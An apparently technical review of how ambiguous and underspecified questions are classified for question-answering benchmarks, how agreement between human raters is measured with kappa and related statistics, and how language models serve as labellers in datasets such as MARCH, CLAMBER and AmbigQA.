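"What is the highest mountain in Europe?" is ambiguous in the ordinary sense, because "Europe" can refer to two areas that give conflicting answers. A rater should label it semantic. The question is not too narrow, since removing "in Europe" would make the answer Mount Everest, which the user didn't ask about. Huang and colleagues would probably put it in their category for unclear perspective, which covers expressions with a settled general meaning that people can apply from several recognized points of view.

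At least one item considered for MARCH has the same problem. Park and colleagues describe two clarified questions about Antarctica that were labelled with this type but define the continent's border differently. Neither is broader than the original question. The filter removed the item because both versions led to the same number.

Another item with this label asks who brought the Hokkien language to a country that lies on the natural boundary between two others. It identifies one of those two only as "the country that hosted the tournament", without naming the tournament. The question has many conditions, but its most obvious fault is a missing detail. These items may not be typical, since they were printed as examples of failure, but they suggest that anyone using the labels could quickly check whether the clarified questions actually drop a condition.

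### Questions that leave something out

People leave details out because spelling everything out takes effort and listeners can usually fill the gaps. Huang describes this as efficient communication rather than a failure. A chatbot is less able to fill the gaps because it has at most a few clues, such as the date, a location inferred from the user's internet address, and earlier chats. Whether a detail is missing therefore depends on the product. For example, "Tell me how to reach New York" lacks a starting point in a plain text box, but not in a phone app that has the user's location.

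In CLAMBER, Zhang and colleagues put 779 questions under "when", 762 under "whom" and 487 under "where", with all other missing details under "what". One of the "whom" questions is "Suggest me some gifts for my mother", and its clarifying question is "What specific preferences does your mother have?" The user has already said who the gift is for, so "whom" covers any missing information about a person. The request also lacks a budget and an occasion, which would go under "what". The New York request likewise lacks both a starting point and a means of transport.

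Almost any request leaves out some detail, so raters need a rule for when to stop looking for gaps. The question "What is the largest manufacturer in China?" has an obvious reading in which manufacturers of every type count, although Zhang and colleagues say that it doesn't specify the type. A more serious gap is that "largest" could refer to revenue or to the number of employees, which may give different answers.

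One possible rule comes from Huang and colleagues' category "missing necessary components", which covers expressions that lack something that normally goes with them. "What's the capital?" belongs here because a capital is always the capital of somewhere. The request for gifts doesn't, because its wording is complete and knowing the mother's tastes would only improve the suggestions. This rule is easy to apply but too strict on its own. "Tell me how to reach New York" is also a complete sentence, but directions from Boston are useless to someone in London.

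Tang and colleagues use a single type, "specify", for both questions whose answers depend on the time, such as the one about Argentina's goals, and broad topics, such as "dinosaurs". This makes sense for a search engine, which can suggest narrower searches in both cases. A system that has to answer in one reply can give an overview of dinosaurs, but for Argentina it has to guess the year, list answers for several years or ask which year the user means.

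Gomm and colleagues sort missing details in a more useful way, by who should supply them. Their work is about questions that a system answers by analysing tables of data, but the idea applies more widely. They distinguish three cases:

- Convention supplies the detail. "The highest mountain" means the highest in the world unless the user says otherwise.
- The system can choose. Someone who asks about the "relationship between" two sets of figures leaves it to the system to pick a suitable measure of correlation.
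- Only the user can supply it. "What is the average temperature?" names no place, and no convention suggests one.

One question can contain several of these gaps. To answer "What is the average summer temperature in Copenhagen?", a system has to decide which months count as summer, which years to include and whether to use the mean or the median. Gomm and colleagues would let the system make reasonable choices and state them so that the user can object. A rater who labels this question simply as missing a detail would group it with the question that names no place, although the system has to ask the user only when the place is missing.

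Gomm and colleagues call such omissions deliberate, a way of dividing the work between user and system. This is hard to reconcile with Belkin's idea, which they also cite, because a user who doesn't know that there are several measures of correlation hasn't delegated the choice between them. Raters can still apply the distinction if they ignore the user's motive and ask only whether any reasonable choice would give a useful answer.

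If a question lacks several details, a single label doesn't show how many of them a system dealt with. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study of assistants that translate requests into database queries, lists every unresolved piece of information in a request and measures the share that the assistant asks about. "What was the population of Georgia?" leaves both the place and the year open, so an assistant that asks only about the place scores 50%. If it then guesses the right year, the study calls the correct answer an "ungrounded success". If it guesses the wrong year, the result is a "silent failure".

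This measure is stricter than the approach of Gomm and colleagues, because an assistant gets credit for a missing detail only if it asks about it. An assistant that used the latest population figure and said so would get no credit for the year, even though most users would be satisfied. A team that uses the measure should leave out details that have a conventional default.

### Questions about tables

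Questions about tables deserve separate treatment because the table itself can cause the uncertainty. *The Problem of Ambiguity in Table Question Answering* (Osés Grijalba, Ureña-López and colleagues, 2026) describes six types using an invented table of six people. It has columns for ID, name, A points, salary and B points, with no explanation of what they mean. The last column of the table below gives the label that follows from the earlier tests for ambiguity.

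| Type | Question | Cause of the uncertainty | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row choice | How many A points does John have? | Two people are called John. | semantic |
| Column choice | How many points does Richard have? | There are two columns of points. | missing detail |
| Ranking ties | List the 3 names of those with the most overall A points | Three people tie for third place. | unambiguous |
| Identification | Who has the least A points? | The answer could be a name, an ID or both. | unambiguous |
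| Units | How many people earn over 3k USD monthly? | The table gives no currency or pay period. | unambiguous |
| Operational | What is the most recently assigned ID? | The table doesn't show when anyone received an ID. | unambiguous |

In four of the six types, the question has one reading. The question about salaries states the currency and the period, but the table doesn't. Three people earn more than $3,000 if its figures are monthly dollars, and nobody does if they are annual dollars. Osés Grijalba and colleagues list the possible answers as one to six, which leaves out zero. The tie for third place doesn't make the ranking question ambiguous either, but it means no list of exactly three names is correct.

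These distinctions matter because asking the user only sometimes helps. A user can say which John they mean but may not know whether the salaries are monthly or annual. In that case, the system has to look for the table's documentation or give a conditional answer. Labels for table questions should therefore record whether the detail is missing from the question or from the data.

Osés Grijalba and colleagues wrote 300 ambiguous questions about 20 real tables and gave them to nine models, without mentioning ambiguity. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, recognising the ambiguity in 52 questions (17%) when it could read the whole table. When the models instead had to write code to search the table, none recognised the ambiguity in more than 15 questions (5%).

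The instructions partly explain these low figures. The models had to write no more than necessary, and in the coding task they saw only the first five rows and could return only a function, with no comment. In the invented table, the second John is in row six, so a model in the coding task could not have detected him unless its code checked for duplicates. When Osés Grijalba and colleagues directly asked whether each question was ambiguous, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, shown the whole table, reached an F1 of 67.6. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of flagged questions that were ambiguous with the share of ambiguous questions that the model flagged.

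Some of the labels behind these scores are doubtful. "Which book is considered the best by our clients?" is labelled clear, while "What is the most important age in the dataset for our study?" is labelled ambiguous. Both depend on a standard that the user hasn't defined. The best book, for example, could be the one with the highest rating or the one on the most wish lists. Osés Grijalba and colleagues print four models' answers to these questions. All four called both questions ambiguous, which counted as an error for the book question.

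Another question, whether any patient weighs more than 100 pounds, is labelled ambiguous because of its units. The table gives weights from 48 to 55 for patients who have been pregnant. These can only be kilograms, and since 48 kilograms is about 106 pounds, the answer is yes.

Researchers can also create questions with missing details by removing something from complete ones. *ODUTQA-MDC* (2026) describes 25,105 questions about tables that were made this way from templates. In SQL, the standard language for database queries, SELECT specifies which columns to show, FROM which tables to use and WHERE which rows to keep. The researchers introduced gaps affecting all three. For FROM, they left out variables such as the city or district. For WHERE, they replaced long names, such as those of building projects, with abbreviations written by a model.

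This method lets the researchers know exactly what is missing from each question. But an abbreviation isn't necessarily a missing detail. If only one project in the table matches the abbreviation, the question still has one reading, and the system only has to match two forms of a name. The method also can't show which details real users leave out, because the researchers chose what to remove.

Gomm and colleagues examined 15 existing benchmarks with the help of a model and found that many questions contain information an ordinary user wouldn't have, such as an exact column heading or an internal order number. The question writers had the table in front of them, and the details they included make it unrealistically easy to find the right data. Even so, only a small share of the questions had a single reading, and that share was lowest in benchmarks for complex analysis. Many of the remaining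 questions specified what to calculate but not exactly which data to use.

### Open requests

The published schemes disagree more about "How should I organize my desk?" than about any factual question. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, the question lacks details under CLAMBER, needs narrowing under Tang and colleagues' scheme, and fits none of the Adobe study's types. Lee and colleagues themselves classify it as "open unambiguous".

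The schemes give different results because they test for different things. CLAMBER and the "specify" type test whether more information would lead to a better answer. It would for the desk question, since advice for a programmer with three screens won't suit someone who paints. Lee and colleagues test whether the answers conflict. "Keep cables out of the way" and "put the things you use most within reach" can appear in the same reply, so by their test the question doesn't need clarifying.

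The choice of test has a large effect on how many questions count as ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues used Dolly, a collection of instructions written by people, as a source of questions with missing details. Lee and colleagues took 1,013 items from the same collection and labelled 948 open, 61 closed (with a single answer or a limited set) and only 4 ambiguous. The two selections aren't directly comparable, because Lee and colleagues deliberately looked for open questions and excluded those that depend on the user. But a detector trained on one set of labels would probably do badly on the other, even though both sets come from Dolly.

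For most assistants, "unambiguous" is the better label for the desk question. General advice helps nearly everyone who asks, and a user with special needs can mention them afterwards. The gift request is closer to ambiguous. A list of ten ideas contains no contradiction, so the request is unambiguous under the answer-conflict test, but a user whose mother can't have flowers in the house or dislikes jewellery may find most of the list useless. A request for directions to New York with no starting point is ambiguous, because nearly every answer would be wrong for nearly everyone who asks.

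A rater can classify such requests by imagining the best answer a system could give without the detail, then asking how many users it would help. The request is open and needs no clarification if the answer would help most users, but a detail is missing if it would help only those in one situation. Raters could reasonably choose either label for the gift request, so the guidelines should include it, or something similar, as a worked example with a fixed label.

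## Measuring agreement between human raters

Two raters with the same guidelines can still label a question differently, as they probably would with the request for gift ideas. To find out how often this happens, researchers give several raters the same questions and compare their labels. They usually take high agreement as a sign that other people could apply the labels in the same way. But the level of agreement depends heavily on which measure they use, how common each label is in the sample, and whether the raters choose the labels themselves or only approve suggested ones.

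### Percentage agreement and kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of questions to which two raters give the same label. Its weakness is that raters can also agree by guessing. If two raters each choose labels at random and call 90% of questions clear, they will agree on 82% of the questions.

In a pilot for *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?*, the study of questions about pictures, pairs of raters agreed 79.5% of the time on whether a question was ambiguous. Whether this is good depends on how many questions they flagged. If each rater flagged half, they would agree 50% of the time by chance. If each flagged a quarter, roughly the share that workers flagged in the main round (307 of 1,249), they would agree about 63% of the time by chance.

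Kappa corrects for this by measuring how far raters get from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree, 0 if they agree exactly as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often. For the picture questions, kappa would be 0.59 if each rater flagged half of them and 0.45 if each flagged a quarter.

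Cohen's kappa, the version for two raters, calculates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label. Suppose Anna and Ben label 100 questions. Both call 25 ambiguous and 55 clear, Anna alone calls another 15 ambiguous, and Ben alone calls another 5 ambiguous. They agree on 80%. Anna calls 40% ambiguous in total and Ben 30%, so chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.3 for "ambiguous" plus 0.6 × 0.7 for "clear", or 0.54. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.57.

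Fleiss' kappa works for three or more raters. Observed agreement is the share of rater pairs that agree on each question, averaged over all questions. If three raters split 2–1, one of the three pairs agrees, so that question scores 1/3. Chance agreement is each label's share of all ratings, squared and then summed over the labels.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats a common rule of thumb that values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong. The rule is unreliable when one label is much more common than the others.

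### When nearly every label is the same

Park and colleagues asked people to check a sample of MARCH. For each item, the raters judged whether the question had the type of ambiguity assigned to it, whether the clarified questions resolved that ambiguity, and whether the long answer contained the short answers without contradiction. An appendix gives kappas of 0.589, 0.851 and −0.006 for these three judgements. The raters agreed 98.9% of the time on both the clarified questions and the long answers, but by the rule of thumb, their kappa for the long answers is no better than guessing.

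The table shows how three raters could produce these kappas with 60 items. In each split, two raters say "yes" and one says "no".

| Judgement | All "yes" | All "no" | Split 2–1 | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of ambiguity | 57 | 1 | 2 | 97.8% | 0.589 |
| Clarified questions | 57 | 2 | 1 | 98.9% | 0.851 |
| Long answer | 59 | 0 | 1 | 98.9% | −0.006 |

For the long answers, 179 of the 180 ratings are "yes", so chance agreement is (179/180)² + (1/180)² = 0.98895. Observed agreement is slightly lower, at 59⅓ out of 60, or 0.98889, so kappa is just below zero. If the one dissenting rater had also said "yes", kappa would have been 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

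For the type of ambiguity, 175 ratings are "yes" and 5 are "no". Chance agreement is 0.946 and observed agreement is 0.978, so kappa is 0.032 / 0.054 = 0.589. If the raters had all said "yes" to the one question that they all rejected, they would still have agreed 97.8% of the time, but kappa would have fallen from a fairly respectable 0.589 to an apparently worthless −0.01.

Park and colleagues attribute the low figure to the predominance of "yes" answers, and the arithmetic supports this explanation. This is called the prevalence effect, and it is common. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of people gave identical scores 97.05% of the time on one measure of conversation quality, but kappa was −0.01. Over 90% of the conversations had received the top score.

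Some researchers instead use Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement between two labels as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of all ratings that went to one label. When nearly all ratings are the same, this estimate is close to zero, so AC1 stays close to the percentage agreement. For the long answers in the table, AC1 would be 0.989.

But AC1 can make agreement look better than it is. For *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), two raters checked 400 questions for ambiguity. Both called 390 clear and 3 ambiguous, and they disagreed on the other 7. Agreement was 98.3%, kappa was 0.453 and AC1 was 0.982. The paper attributes the low kappa to the imbalance "rather than genuine disagreement". However, the raters did disagree about which questions were ambiguous, agreeing on only 3 of the 10 that at least one of them flagged. If each had flagged 5 questions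 with no overlap, AC1 would still have been 0.97.

That study only needed to show that ambiguous questions were rare, and both raters flagged at most 2% of questions. The 3 out of 10 figure matters more for using the individual flags.

A low kappa on unbalanced data can therefore be a real warning. Suppose two raters each label 95% of ambiguous questions and 95% of clear questions correctly, and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 90.5% of questions however many are ambiguous, but kappa changes a great deal:

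| Share of questions that are ambiguous | Agreement | Kappa | Share of one rater's flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 95% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.45 | 50% |
| 1% | 90.5% | 0.14 | 16% |

The raters are equally skilled in every row. In the last row, though, most of the questions they flag as ambiguous are actually clear, so their flags are unreliable. Kappa falls as the flags become less reliable, while percentage agreement stays the same.

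The safest approach is to publish the counts, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* does, because readers can then calculate any measure they want. Reporting an uncertainty range also helps. In one set of labels from *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated benchmarks, the raters were unanimous 84% of the time, with an AC1 of 0.88 and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.25. The uncertainty range for that kappa includes zero, so the sample was too unbalanced for kappa to show whether the raters agreed more than they would by chance.

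### Two sets of figures for MARCH

The main table in the MARCH paper gives kappas of 0.92 for the type of ambiguity, 0.89 for the clarified questions and 0.95 for the long answers, which are much higher than those in the appendix. The text also reports that five raters judged 60 items, giving 300 answers to each question, whereas the appendix figures are consistent with three raters.

The published percentages are hard to reconcile with the higher kappas. Raters said "yes" to the type of ambiguity in 94% of cases for both syntactic and semantic questions, and in 92% for general ones. With 20 questions of each type, majority votes could only give multiples of 5%, so the percentages must count individual answers, of which 20 out of 300 were "no". Even if those 20 fell on as few questions as possible, Fleiss' kappa could not exceed 0.81. For the long answers, only 8 of the 300 were "no", and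 the highest possible kappa is 0.42. The kappas of 0.92 and 0.95 presumably come from another formula or another set of ratings.

The MIRAGE and MARCH versions of the paper also report the same percentages, although the first describes 1,142 questions and the second 2,209. Both may be reporting the same check.

Raters also judged 60 items taken from before other models had filtered out the weaker ones. They rejected the assigned type of ambiguity in 36 of 300 answers, including 17% of those about syntactic questions. The filter used the same criteria as the human check, so it left few wrong labels for the raters to find. A kappa for the unfiltered sample, which had more wrong labels, would be more informative.

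The paper reports a separate kappa of 0.89 for two graduate students who answered 60 MARCH questions with access to web search. This kappa concerns their performance at answering questions, so it is not evidence that people agree on ambiguity types.

### Confirming, choosing and writing

The MARCH raters judged whether a proposed type was right, which is easier than choosing a type. A person who has overlooked one reading of the telescope question will probably recognise it once someone points it out. But raters may accept a weak suggestion that they would never have made themselves, such as the syntactic label on the IndyCar question. If the guidelines allow an unclear pronoun to count as either syntactic or semantic, the same rater could accept both labels on separate occasions.

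Zhang and colleagues used a similar design for CLAMBER but chose their raters more strictly. They tested eight language experts on 50 examples and kept the five who passed. Four experts checked each item, where they could see the label and any clarifying question, and the fifth combined their verdicts. They discussed disagreements and discarded items they couldn't settle. Two of the paper's authors then reviewed 400 items and judged 92.4% of the labels correct.

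Zhang and colleagues do not report a kappa for these labels. They report a Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, of more than 0.70 in every category, but it measures agreement on the quality of clarifying questions written by models. The 92.4% was also calculated after the experts had thrown out the most disputed items, which a team labelling its users' questions can't do. The experts were instructed to judge only whether a question was ambiguous and whether the clarifying question helped, so they could approve the question about who played Thanos without considering whether it belongs under "what" or "lexical".

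The workers who built AmbigQA had a harder task, because they had to find the answers and write the clarified questions from scratch. Min and colleagues compared two workers' independent answers and got an F1 of 60.8. The score needs no correction for chance, since two people are very unlikely to type the same answer by guessing. But it doesn't directly measure agreement about ambiguity. If one worker answers "Tbilisi" to the Georgia question and another answers "Tbilisi" and "Atlanta", their F1 is 67, although they disagree about whether the question is ambiguous. If two workers each list two release dates for a film and share only one, their F1 is 50, although both think the question is ambiguous.

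The two workers matched exactly on 37% of questions, so a third worker didn't check those. For 76% of questions, all the annotations passed unchanged. If that 76% includes the unchecked 37%, the checkers changed something in 38% of the questions they saw (24 of every 63).

An unchanged annotation may still be incomplete. Two answer lists of different lengths could both pass, and Min and colleagues used the shorter one to count how many questions had several answers. AmbigQA may therefore contain more ambiguous questions than its statistics suggest.

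Co-authors compared their own answers with the workers' on 50 checked questions and found an F1 of 89.0. The gap between 60.8 and 89.0 suggests that checking improved the answers a lot, though the two figures compare different people. The gap also casts some doubt on AmbigQA's training portion, which nobody checked.

Lee and colleagues tested whether raters could choose among their four classes. Two raters independently labelled 150 questions: 50 surface-detectable, 35 knowledge-dependent, 35 closed and 30 open. They agreed on 88%, with a published kappa of 0.81. Because no class dominates, the prevalence effect hardly matters. Guessing in these proportions would produce about 26% agreement, so 88% agreement gives a kappa of 0.84, slightly above the published value.

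However, a third of those questions were easy to classify, because they came from the surface-detectable class, which includes strings like "iuuui" and fragments like "what is the". If the two raters agreed on all 50, they agreed on 82 of the other 100, and kappa for those would be about 0.73. The result is also weak evidence of how often the raters would agree on ordinary searches, where the classes are far from equal in size.

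It also matters that the raters were authors, because people who have written a set of rules together have usually discussed many examples and remember what they decided. Two authors might treat a film's premiere and its general release the same way because they once talked about it, even if the written merge rules don't mention dates. Their agreement shows that the classes make sense to the people who invented them, but an outside rater who has only the written guidelines might do worse.

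The same caution applies to *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026), a study of when a system should ask its user to clarify. Two authors labelled 80 queries as ambiguous or clear and disagreed on 4, with a kappa of 0.875. The sample contained 20 ambiguous queries, 40 clear ones picked at random, and 20 "hard negatives", which look ambiguous but are clear from the conversation. For example, "When are the services of this division available?" is clear if the user has just mentioned working in the Northeast division.

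All 4 disagreements were among the 20 hard negatives, and the raters agreed on all 60 other queries. If they called the remaining 16 hard negatives clear, as the dataset does, kappa for the hard negatives alone is zero or slightly negative. This is partly the prevalence effect again, but it also means the overall kappa of 0.875 comes from the easy queries. A team that wants to know whether its raters can handle borderline cases should report agreement on those cases separately.

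He and colleagues also asked both raters to write a clarifying question for each of the 20 ambiguous queries. Their wording differed, but they identified the same unclear term and the same options. This is stronger evidence of agreement than matching labels, since two people can call a question ambiguous while thinking of different readings.

None of these studies had people choose between syntactic ambiguity, semantic ambiguity, general ambiguity and missing detail. The MARCH raters only confirmed types, the CLAMBER experts were not instructed to check them, and the classes in the study by Lee and colleagues are not linguistic types. We therefore don't know how well people agree when they pick the type themselves. The problems with pronouns and fragments suggest that they would agree less often than the published kappas imply.

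A team could measure agreement between raters by giving people who did not write the guidelines a sample of questions, with roughly equal numbers of each type of ambiguity and some clear questions that look ambiguous. The raters should write clarified versions of each question before they choose a type, and should not see any proposed label. A separate random sample of users' questions would show how often the raters agree in practice.

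The team should also calculate kappa for each type of ambiguity. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), people rated answers on several qualities. Kappa was 0.63 for completeness but only 0.12 to 0.27 for relevancy, structural clarity and scope adherence. Kappa for all the ratings combined was 0.54, which makes agreement look fairly good. A single kappa for all types could similarly hide a type that raters can't recognise.

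### Disagreement as information

All these measures treat disagreement as a defect, but raters may disagree because the material has more than one reading. *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction* (2017) cites research on part-of-speech labels, such as "noun" and "verb", in which most disagreements concerned cases that linguists debate and few were simple mistakes.

*Exposing ambiguities in a relation-extraction gold standard with crowdsourcing* (2015) found that crowd workers disagreed on the same sentences as experts. Three experts, and later a group of crowd workers, labelled 60 sentences by the relationship they describe between a drug and a disease. The crowd's average agreement score was 92% on sentences where all three experts had agreed and 50% where only two had. Carelessness alone would not explain this pattern, because it would cause disagreement on different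 sentences in each group.

In the original Google dataset behind AmbigQA, five people answered each test question, and any two of their answers matched only 49.2% of the time. Min and colleagues attribute this disagreement largely to ambiguous questions. Some of it must also come from their method, which compared the text of the answers and so could count two wordings of the same answer as different.

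Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, tested whether ambiguity causes people to disagree. They built AMBIENT, a set of 1,645 sentence pairs in which the second sentence may follow from the first, contradict it, or do neither ("neutral"). A pair can have several correct labels if one of its sentences has several readings. Linguistics students labelled most of the pairs and wrote a clarified version for each reading. The researchers then checked and combined the students' work.

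In one pair, the first sentence is "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" and the second is "The cat was not hit by a car." The label is neutral if the speaker is worried about the cat, because the cat may not have been hit, but contradiction if the speaker is breaking bad news.

Liu and colleagues showed each ambiguous pair to nine crowd workers, who each chose a single label. For the pair about the cat, seven chose neutral and two chose contradiction. Across all the pairs, Fleiss' kappa was 0.12. The workers then judged which interpretations of the ambiguous sentence were plausible. Finally, they labelled the pairs again with each interpretation in place of the original sentence, and kappa rose to 0.67. For the cat pair, all nine chose neutral when the interpretation used "I'm worried" and contradiction when it used "I'm sorry to share that".

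The workers usually recognised the readings they hadn't chosen. They accepted the linguists' interpretations as plausible 96.7% of the time, compared with 46.7% for a decoy made by translating the sentence into Yorùbá and back. The decoys were often close paraphrases, so accepting one was not always a mistake, but the gap suggests that the workers weren't just approving everything.

The experiment shows that ambiguity can cause much of the disagreement about a sentence, and that people mostly agree once someone has spelled out the readings. It doesn't show what share of disagreement in ordinary data comes from ambiguity, because it included only pairs that linguists had identified as ambiguous. The workers had also just seen the interpretations side by side, which must have made the intended difference easier to notice.

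Some disagreement remained after clarification. When "John and Anna are married" was reworded as "John and Anna are both married", seven workers chose neutral for "John and Anna are not a couple", but two thought it followed. Those two may have reasoned that nobody would say "both married" of people who were married to each other.

Four of the authors reviewed and merged the students' labels. To measure agreement at this stage, all four labelled the same 50 pairs. Their kappas were 0.65 for whether the second sentence could follow from the first, 0.62 for whether it could contradict it, and 0.44 for whether neutral was possible. Agreement on neutral was only moderate, even though all four knew the project well and could choose several labels.

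People labelling questions should keep every rater's answer. If six people answer the Georgia question with "Tbilisi" and three with "Atlanta", a majority vote deletes the evidence that the question is ambiguous. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) warns that data made by majority vote is artificial, and recommends using more workers per item than usual.

Disagreement often doesn't show up when there are only a few raters. If Liu and colleagues had used only three of their nine workers for the sentence about the cat, all three would have chosen the same label in 42% of the possible groups of three. Unanimity among three raters is therefore weak evidence that a question is clear.

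### Disagreement as a fault in the guidelines

Raters also disagree because they lack instructions. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had 24 linguistics students label sentences from TED talks by whether each sentence expressed an emotion, judged a person or assessed a thing. Two students labelled each talk. Their kappa for whether a sentence expressed any evaluation exceeded 0.50 in only four of eleven subject areas, and agreement on the kind of evaluation was generally lower.

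One sentence described biologists who get "furious" because there is "absolutely" no evidence of life beyond Earth. The guidelines allowed more than one label per sentence, but each student labelled a part that the other missed. Imamovic and colleagues suggest dividing long sentences into clauses. They also acknowledge that their guidelines lacked clear limits, for instance on whether to focus on stated or implied evaluations. More raters would probably not have helped much, because they could also have missed one of the parts.

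The students could label a sentence "Ambiguous" if they couldn't tell which kind of evaluation applied. The label was useless as a measure because the students did not apply it to the same sentences. Raters labelling questions would probably choose a similar option for several reasons, including real ambiguity, poor understanding and tiredness. Asking them to write two clarified versions of the question is better, because a rater who is merely unsure will not be able to.

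Agreement can also be high when the labels are wrong. On talks about entertainment, the students agreed with one another relatively well about which sentences were evaluative, but their agreement with an experienced linguist was among the lowest for any subject. Strict but mistaken guidelines can produce the same result. A rule that every question containing a year is clear would bring kappa close to 1 for such questions, but raters would wrongly label "What was the population of Georgia in 2010?" as clear, even though Georgia could be the country or the US state.

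A disagreement between raters can be useful information or a fault in the guidelines, depending on what they disagree about. If they give different answers to a question, they may have understood it differently, and the disagreement is worth keeping. If they write the same clarified questions but choose different types of ambiguity, they understand the question the same way and disagree only about the label. For example, if half the raters call "When did he land on the moon?" syntactic and the other half call it semantic, the split is not evidence about the question, and the guidelines need a rule for pronouns.

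A team can usually find out why two raters disagree by showing each the other's clarified questions and asking again, much as Liu and colleagues did. If a rater accepts a reading they had overlooked, the question is ambiguous. If they reject it as far-fetched, the guidelines need a standard for how plausible a reading has to be. The team should calculate agreement from the labels raters gave before seeing each other's questions, because later labels are not independent.

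## Using language models as raters and detectors

Park and colleagues used language models to label the 24,834 questions in MuSiQue. Human labels would have cost about $41,000 at the rate AmbigQA paid, which was $1.65 for a fully checked question. Models can work as raters, which label a fixed set of questions once, or as detectors, which decide whether a question is ambiguous while the user waits. Someone using raters can discard doubtful cases, but a detector has to classify every question.

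### How models labelled MuSiQue

Four models acted as raters: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model judged every question separately for syntactic, general and semantic ambiguity. A question received a label only if all four models agreed.

GPT-4.1 then wrote at least two clarified questions for each label and split them into simpler ones for searching Wikipedia. When a passage clearly supported an answer to a clarified question, GPT-4.1 wrote a short answer, and it then combined the short answers into a long one. The other three models checked every part of each item, including the type, and only items that all three approved stayed in the dataset.

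| Stage | Syntactic | General | Semantic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled by all four models | 8,642 | 11,703 | 9,544 | 29,889 |
| After answer writing | 6,675 | 8,433 | 7,034 | 22,142 |
| Before the final filter | 1,239 | 1,440 | 1,651 | 4,330 |
| Final count in MIRAGE | 176 | 232 | 734 | 1,142 |
| Final count in MARCH | 739 | 736 | 734 | 2,209 |

Since no question could have more than three labels, at least 2,528 questions must have had two or three.

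About 80% of the items were lost between answer writing and the final filter. Park and colleagues describe two steps that seem to fall between these stages: GPT-4.1 shortened long answers, and they then dropped items whose answers matched. If those steps explain the loss, most of the items that all four models had called ambiguous had the same answer for both clarified questions. Some of these questions may have had latent ambiguity, but others were probably clear questions that GPT-4.1 had only paraphrased.

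The two versions of the dataset have the same counts up to the final filter but differ after it. In MIRAGE, 14% of the syntactic items passed the filter. The MARCH total is 60% of the same starting number. The share of general items rose from 16% to 51%, while the semantic count stayed the same. Park and colleagues don't explain the change. A looser filter should have let through more semantic items too, and the three totals are nearly equal, so they seem to have wanted to balance the types. It isn't clear where the extra 563 syntactic items came from. If they include items that the first filter rejected, the syntactic labels in MARCH are probably less reliable than the semantic ones.

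People checked only items that already had answers, so the share of correct labels among the original 29,889 is unknown.

### Why researchers require unanimity

Counting a question as ambiguous only when all four raters flag it removes most false alarms, if the raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose 200 of 1,000 questions are ambiguous, and each rater flags 80% of the ambiguous questions and 20% of the clear ones. A single rater flags 160 of each, so half of the flags are right. All four raters together flag about 82 of the ambiguous questions (0.8⁴, or 41%) and about one of the clear ones (0.2⁴, or 0.16%).

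The table compares this rule with less strict ones. Precision is the share of flagged questions that are ambiguous, and recall is the share of ambiguous questions that the raters find.

| Rule | Ambiguous questions flagged | Clear questions flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 160 | 160 | 50% | 80% |
| At least two of four | 195 | 145 | 57% | 97% |
| At least three of four | 164 | 22 | 88% | 82% |
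| All four | 82 | 1 | 98% | 41% |

Requiring a unanimous vote suits a benchmark, where losing good questions does less harm than keeping bad ones. It's a poor way to measure how common ambiguity is, because it would flag only 83 questions here when 200 are ambiguous. Requiring at least three of the four votes would flag 186, most of them correctly.

The models that labelled MuSiQue can't have behaved like the raters in this example. Even if every question were ambiguous, four such raters would unanimously flag only 41% of them, yet the models unanimously flagged 47% of the MuSiQue questions as over-specific. They also unanimously flagged 35% as syntactically ambiguous, and for four such raters to do that, 85% of the questions would have to be syntactically ambiguous. Either the models flagged questions far more often than these raters would, or they tended to flag the same ones.

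The prompts could have caused the results for both syntactic ambiguity and over-specific questions. The prompt for syntactic ambiguity lists 18 phenomena and accepts any one of them. Two of these, relative clauses and chains like "the birthplace of the performer of", are common in MuSiQue because its questions consist of several linked steps. For over-specific questions, all four models saw the same three numbers from the search engine, so a misleading number could have affected them all.

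### What happens when models share mistakes

Suppose each rater still flags 160 of the 800 clear questions, but all four flag the same 40, perhaps because those questions contain a phrase that looks ambiguous. Requiring unanimity can't remove those 40, so precision falls from 98% to 67%. If the raters share 80 false alarms, precision falls to 51%, about the same as a single rater's, while recall is still only 41%. If the raters' misses also overlapped, recall under unanimity would rise, but no voting rule can recover an ambiguous question that every model misses.

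Models share many of their mistakes in other labelling tasks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each sentence pair, the correct label was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they always err together. A standard formula converts the average correlation r into a number of independent votes:

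effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Nine models therefore count as about 2.2 independent votes, and four with the same correlation would count as 1.8. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the unanimous answers scored as wrong may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs that had divided the 100 people, and a model that chose a reasonable minority reading was marked wrong.

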